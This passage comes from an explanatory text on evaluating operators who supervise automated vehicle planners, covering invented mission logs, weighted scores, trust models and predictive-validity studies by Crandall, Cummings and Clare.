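A high score may also come from easy questions. Popowski and colleagues compared posts that the algorithm ranked far apart, so people might have done worse with posts ranked closer together. In the invented mission, a question is easy if three of the four vehicles are on the ground with empty batteries. The evaluator could sort the 20 questions in each run into routine and hard ones.

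| Invented answers | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions answered correctly | 6 of 8 (75%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| All questions answered correctly | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Run B scored higher almost entirely because it had more routine questions. On the hard questions, the operator did no better than chance in either run. If half the questions in each run had been routine, the same success rates on each type of question would have given overall scores of 50% in run A and 53% in run B.

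The remedy is to decide before the test which questions count as hard, ask the same number of them in each run, and report the scores for hard and easy questions separately. Comparing the operator's score with that of a simple rule also helps. If the planner assigns eight of the 20 tasks to vehicle 3, someone who always answers "vehicle 3" scores 40%, so an operator who scores 45% has shown little understanding of the planner.

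### Questions that teach or distract

Asking operators to predict the planner's next assignment takes up their time and can also change the ability it is meant to measure. An operator who is asked repeatedly may start to study how the planner chooses. Withholding the right answers limits this learning but does not prevent it, because the operator soon sees which vehicle sets off.

One remedy is to have some operators fly the same mission without questions. If they perform differently, the questions probably affected the mission. The evaluator can then ask both groups the same new questions after the mission to see whether the operators learned anything from the earlier ones. The evaluator can instead ask all the questions afterwards, using recordings that stop just before each decision. This does not disturb the mission, but operators may answer better without the time pressure of a real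 mission.

Practice with feedback is useful for measuring how well people can learn to predict the system. Popowski and colleagues gave feedback for this reason, then tested people without it. A test of what operators already know should not include practice with feedback.

### Systems that change

A high score can go out of date when the system changes. Popowski and colleagues did not change the algorithms during their experiment, and they say their results do not show how people adapt to changes. In *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, Gero and others report that people playing a word-guessing game tended to revise their mental models when something unexpected happened. An operator may therefore keep an old mental model until the new software does something surprising, which could happen during an emergency.

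Evaluators can look for such surprises in advance by running the old and new versions of the planner on the same situations from earlier missions. If the new version chooses a different vehicle in five of 50 situations, they can ask operators about those five. An operator who gives the old answers needs retraining, even if they would have got the other 45 right and scored 90% overall. For a planner that keeps learning during use, evaluators can repeat the comparison at regular intervals and retest operators whenever more than a set number of the planner's choices change. They should record the date and software version with each score, since a score for one version is weak evidence of how well the operator can predict a later one.

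## Reading the measures together and testing whether they predict performance

The operator predicted the planner's choices more often in run B, but run A completed more tasks. The next table compares the main results from the invented log.

| Invented log | Run A | Run B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per operator-hour | 18 | 15 | A |
| Tasks completed per kilowatt-hour | 3.0 | 3.75 | B |
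| High-priority tasks completed | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | B |
| Reassignments per hour | 78 | 33 | B, if the plans still respond to events |
| Events answered in time with a new plan | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | A |
| Utilization | 70% | 40% | Depends on the mission |
| Affected vehicles looked at within ten seconds | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | B |
| Delegation, not counting accepted plans | 75% | 60% | Depends on the planner |
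| Planted wrong plans accepted | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 | B |
| Correct predictions | 45% | 70% | B, but with easier questions |

Run B leads on more rows, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because the number of rows for each measure is arbitrary. A planner that misses four of ten important events may be unusable, however well it does on the other rows.

### What a weighted total hides

To compute a weighted total, an evaluator multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the evaluator uses four results from the log: tasks completed (75% in run A, 62.5% in run B), events answered in time (90% and 60%), affected vehicles looked at promptly (60% and 90%) and correct predictions (45% and 70%). In the next table, only the weight on tasks completed changes. The other three weights stay at 1, and each total is divided by the sum of the weights.

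| Weight on tasks completed | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 67.9 |

The scores 67.5 and 70.6 alone do not show that run B's lead depends on the weight. The lead also depends on how the measures are scaled. If the better run on each measure scored 100 and the other scored 0, each run would score 100 on two measures, and equal weights would give a tie.

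In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme show how much a predicted gain can depend on the weight given to lost vehicles. Operators directed simulated vehicles that collected objects from a building, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost. The researchers predicted that two software aids together would raise the score of an eight-vehicle team by 59%. If the aids doubled the cost of a vehicle, so that each loss counted twice, the predicted gain fell to 36%.

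### Minimum thresholds and trade-offs

The evaluator can ask the mission's owner for the worst acceptable result on each measure that matters, instead of calculating a total. Suppose the owner of the invented mission wants at least 60% of tasks completed, at least 80% of important events answered in time, and no more than half of the planted wrong plans accepted. Run A fails because the operator accepted six of eight wrong plans. Run B fails because the planner answered only six of ten events. Neither version is ready for use, and the owner knows what to fix in each.

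A threshold needs enough data to be reliable. If the planner in run B answered 80% of important events in the long run, it would still answer six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. More events would reduce the risk of rejecting a good planner by chance.

If several versions pass, the evaluator can drop any version that another one matches or beats on every measure. Choosing among the rest involves trade-offs. Suppose version C completes 17 tasks and keeps the operator busy for 30 minutes, while version D completes 19 tasks and keeps the operator busy for 39 minutes. The owner has to decide whether two more tasks are worth nine more minutes of the operator's attention. Setting a weight requires the same judgement, but stating the choice this way lets everyone see that judgement.

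### One pattern with several explanations

Run A combines high delegation with low prediction accuracy, which could have several explanations. The most obvious is that the operator trusts a planner they do not understand. Alternatively, the operator may have had no time to check its plans or learn how it works, or may know when it is likely to fail and see no need to predict which vehicle it will choose at other times. The planner's choices may also be hard for anyone to predict.

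To separate these explanations, the evaluator could plant wrong plans in a quieter mission, as described earlier, and ask both the operator and someone who knows the planner well the same prediction questions.

| Explanation | Wrong plans the operator accepts with little else to do | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Too much trust | Many, though the operator finds the errors when asked to look | Still poor |
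| Too little time | Few | Better than in the busy mission |
| Justified reliance | Few, as in the busy mission | Poor for routine choices, good for failures |
| Unpredictable planner | Few or many | Poor even for the expert |

The operator in run A caught wrong plans only in quiet periods, which suggests a lack of time. However, most of the prediction questions were hard and most of the planner's revisions were needless, so both may also have contributed to the low score.

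### Predicting results at another team size

A measure has predictive validity if its value in one situation helps to predict performance in another. Evaluators need such measures because they cannot test every team size, mission and version of the software. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, looked for them in three classes:

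- Interaction efficiency is how much a vehicle benefits from the operator's attention, and how long that attention takes.
- Neglect efficiency is how well a vehicle performs while the operator attends to something else.
- Attention-allocation efficiency is how well the operator divides time between vehicles, including how often the operator chooses the vehicle that most needs help.

Times alone do not fully describe the first two classes, so Crandall and Cummings also use a vehicle's average performance. For neglect, this is

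Average performance = (1/NT) × ∫ *E*[NI(*t*)] d*t*, from 0 to NT

where NT is neglect time and *E*[NI(*t*)] is the vehicle's expected performance after the operator has ignored it for time *t*. An invented vehicle that works at full performance for four minutes and at half performance for two has an average of (4 + 1)/6, or 83%. Another vehicle with the same six-minute neglect time could have a much lower average.

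In a test of the measures, twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles in eight-minute missions. The vehicles fetched objects from a maze that was unmapped at the start. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image. Any vehicle still in the maze at the end counted as lost.

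Teams of two vehicles collected just under eight objects on average. The average rose by about three objects as teams grew to six vehicles, then levelled off. Operators lost more vehicles with teams of six and eight than with smaller teams, so Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six, with the exact size depending on how much an object is worth compared with a vehicle. Larger teams also fetched more objects from deep inside the maze, so a plain count of objects understates how much more work they did.

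*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives the average times from this study. The last two rows below show the results of applying the two fan-out formulas described earlier to those averages.

| Vehicles in the team | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction time (seconds) | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Neglect time (seconds) | 22.3 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 52.2 |
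| Waiting time (seconds) | 8.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 67.6 |
| Estimated fan-out without waiting | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Estimated fan-out with waiting | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

An evaluator who had tested only teams of two would have estimated a fan-out of 2.2, about half of what operators could manage. (The paper gives 2.45, which does not match its own averages and is also far too low.) Including waiting time makes the estimates consistent across team sizes, but all of them are less than half the observed minimum of four.

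The estimates that leave out waiting time vary because neglect time more than doubled between the smallest and largest teams, although the vehicles were the same. Operators with two vehicles often changed a vehicle's route before it reached its goal, while those with eight left vehicles alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore depended on the operator's habits and the mission as well as on the vehicle.

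Crandall and Cummings tried two more methods. Counting how many vehicles were active at once gave an estimate of about four vehicles with data from teams of eight, but too low an estimate with data from small teams. A calculation based on the vehicles' performance gave a best team size of five from the six-vehicle data and three from all the other data. None of the four methods consistently predicted the observed range.

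They then built a simulation that used all three classes. From the data for one team size, it modelled how vehicles behaved with and without attention, which vehicle the operator chose next, and how long the choice took. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction. The predictions followed the observed trends, but tended to slightly underestimate the number of objects collected and slightly overestimate the number of vehicles lost. The errors were larger when the predicted team size was further from the measured one, especially when the data came from teams of two.

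One likely reason is that operators chose the right vehicle less often as the team grew, so their choices with two vehicles poorly predicted their choices with eight. Crandall and Cummings suggest measuring several team sizes and combining the results. To predict performance with eight vehicles, for example, an evaluator could test teams of four and six instead of two.

### Predicting the effect of a new design

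In the same study, operators who took longer to find cities tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.72. This suggested that help with the search would improve the results. Crandall and colleagues later tested such an aid with 64 people, using four versions of the system with 16 people each:

- The basic version had no aids.
- The search-aid version suggested two possible cities, and was right 70% to 75% of the time.
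- The automatic-goal version let idle vehicles choose their own destinations after giving the operator 15 seconds to object.
- The combined version had both aids.

The researchers built their model only from data on the basic version. For every second, the log recorded which vehicle the operator was helping and which of 22 states each vehicle was in, such as waiting for a destination. To predict the effect of the search aid, they replaced the recorded search times with times from a separate test, which were about five seconds shorter on average. To predict the effect of automatic goals, they found the points where a vehicle had sat idle for 15 seconds and replaced what followed with records of vehicles that had just received a destination.

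The model made 24 predictions, for two results (objects collected and vehicles lost) in three new versions at four team sizes. Twenty-two fell within the 95% interval around the observed average. The other two were too low for vehicles lost by teams of two with automatic goals, and too high for objects collected by teams of four with both aids.

This is better evidence for the model than reproducing the data used to build it. But with only 16 people per version, the intervals were wide, which made the test fairly easy to pass. Only the basic and combined versions differed significantly in objects collected, so a forecast that each aid alone would change nothing might have done nearly as well. Comparing the model with that forecast would be a harder test.

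### A prediction that failed

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), the final report on this research, describes a clearer failure. Crandall and Cummings used the model to find a better order for attending to eight vehicles. Operators had been sending too many vehicles into the maze near the end, so the recommended strategy gave sending them in a low priority during the last three minutes. The model predicted that operators who followed the strategy would lose far fewer vehicles.

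Twelve people tried three versions of the control panel. In one, they chose vehicles themselves. In another, the panel highlighted the recommended vehicles. In the third, the software chose the next vehicle, and people almost always followed the strategy.

When the software chose the vehicle, people collected significantly fewer objects and lost fewer than half as many vehicles as the model had predicted. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the earlier study, apparently because people needed time to understand the situation of a vehicle they had not chosen. When the researchers put the longer times into the model, both predictions fell within the 95% intervals. However, an evaluator would not have known those times before running the experiment.

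The recommended strategy also brought no detectable benefit. Scores were slightly but not significantly higher (p = 0.609) when people chose vehicles themselves or could ignore the highlighted ones. The model had treated the choice of vehicle and the length of each interaction as independent, but changing one changed the other.

### Clare's model of trust

Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have lost more vehicles than expected with automatic goals because they trusted the automation too much. The model in that study could not represent excessive trust. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) models operators who use the simulator from the replanning experiments and includes their trust in the automation.

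In the model, the operator compares the area searched so far with what they expected. If the search falls short, the operator trusts the planner less and creates more search tasks, which usually improves the search. But the extra tasks take time, and the model assumes that overload makes the operator's actions less useful once utilization passes about 70%.

Clare first compared the model with two earlier experiments. R² in the table shows how closely the model followed changes during the mission, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

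| | 20-minute missions | Busier 10-minute missions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in area searched by the end | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| R² for area searched | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| R² for utilization | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| R² for search tasks created | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| R² for replanning rate | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.00 |

The model reproduced the mission's result much better than it reproduced what operators did. The close match for area searched is limited evidence for the model, because the area searched can only grow during a mission and many models would produce a similar curve. Clare also used software to fit settings such as initial trust to the data separately for each group of missions. Neither experiment recorded trust during the missions, so these comparisons could not show whether the model represented trust correctly.

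Clare also applied the model to a simulated search for victims in a building, in which pairs of people supervised 24 robots. He had to change the model itself, for example by removing replanning, which that system did not have, and by treating half of the 34 victims as one operator's share.

### The trust experiment

Clare then predicted the results of a new experiment and tested the predictions with 48 people, who each flew two 20-minute missions. Some read favourable comments about the planner from earlier users, some read unfavourable comments, and some read none. During the mission, a graph compared each person's progress with either a high or a low reference line. The graph was up to date in one mission and delayed in the other.

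| Change | Predicted effect on area searched | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable comments instead of favourable ones | 12% more | No detectable effect of comments (p = 0.984) |
| High reference line instead of low | 8% more | No detectable effect (p = 0.961) |
| Delayed graph | 5% less | No detectable effect (p = 0.486) |

The thesis's best-known result comes from a subgroup of 18 people who played computer or video games at least weekly. The five who had read unfavourable comments searched 66.0% of the area on average, and the six who had read favourable comments searched 59.6%. The claim that lowering gamers' initial trust improved performance by 10% is based on this comparison.

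The evidence for that claim is weak. The difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086), and neither group differed significantly from gamers who had read no comments. The experiment therefore does not show that lowering gamers' trust works better than leaving it unchanged. The favourable comments may have made performance worse.

Some evidence suggests how trust could have affected the search. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments reported less trust, asked for new plans more often and created more search tasks than those who had read favourable ones. Across all participants, the missions that covered the most area also tended to begin with lower trust. However, the comments had no apparent overall benefit, and non-gamers often behaved much the same whichever comments they read.

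Lower trust may also have led to mistakes. In 14 missions, operators destroyed a target they should have left alone, and 11 of those missions involved people who had read unfavourable comments. Clare suggests that these people had less attention to spare, because they answered two of the test messages more slowly. Measuring only the area searched would have missed these mistakes.

The high reference line failed for a different reason. It was meant to raise expectations so that people would work harder, but people who saw it reported lower expectations, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration. Clare reran the model with a much smaller difference in expectations, and its results then matched the area searched. Like Crandall and Cummings's corrected interaction times, the rerun explains the failure but does not count as a successful prediction.

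### Statistical limits

A small sample gives only an imprecise estimate of a correlation. If the correlation of −0.72 between search time and score comes from one pair of averages for each of the 12 participants, its 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to −0.24, so the link could be very strong or fairly weak.

The 11 gamers in Clare's comparison flew 22 missions, and the analysis appears to treat each mission as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

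People also improve with practice. Crandall and colleagues found that performance levelled off only after three practice sessions. The 64 people in their later study had three, but the 12 in the earlier team-size study had only one full session, so they were probably still learning during the test. Varying the order of the team sizes keeps practice from favouring one of them, but it does not remove the variation that learning adds to the scores. For the invented mission, the evaluator could train operators until their scores stop rising, then start recording.

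Two measures can also be correlated because both depend on a third factor. In Clare's experiment, frequent gamers were busy for less of the mission and reported more trust in the planner. Gaming experience could therefore explain a correlation between lower utilization and higher trust, even if trusting the planner doesn't save work. A weighted total that includes several related measures would count the same underlying difference more than once.

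Comparing five measures with two mission results in two groups of operators takes 20 tests, so at least one false positive is likely. A finding that appears only in a subgroup, such as Clare's gamers, needs a new experiment designed to test it.

An evaluator can check whether a measure improves predictions by testing it on operators whose data were not used to build the model. Suppose a model uses each operator's result in one mission to predict the number of tasks they complete in the next, with an average error of 2.4 tasks. If adding a measure of mental-model accuracy lowers the error to 1.8 tasks for new operators, the measure improves the predictions. If the error stays at 2.4, it does not, though it may still help explain mistakes.

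### From the simulator to the field

Crandall and Cummings say that the results of their 12-person study do not generalise to real robots. Their simulated vehicles always had their exact location, which real ones often lack. Even small equipment changes can affect results. Before their 2008 experiment, a computer upgrade changed how the mouse wheel worked, and people found cities much faster than in the earlier studies. The researchers had to put the new search times into the model before they could test its predictions.

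The field exercise at Fort Campbell used real vehicles, but it included only two commanders, too few to show whether differences in workload predict differences in performance.

A better test would be to record the simulator's predictions first, then run a few of the same conditions with real vehicles. Suppose the simulator predicts 18 completed tasks for version A of the invented system and 15 for version B. If the real vehicles complete 14 and 11, the simulator overestimated both versions but correctly predicted which would do better and by how much. If they complete 12 and 14, it was wrong about which would do better. Version A sends out new plans more often, so a slow radio link could delay its vehicles more. The evaluator could check this by adding the same delay to the simulator and repeating the comparison.
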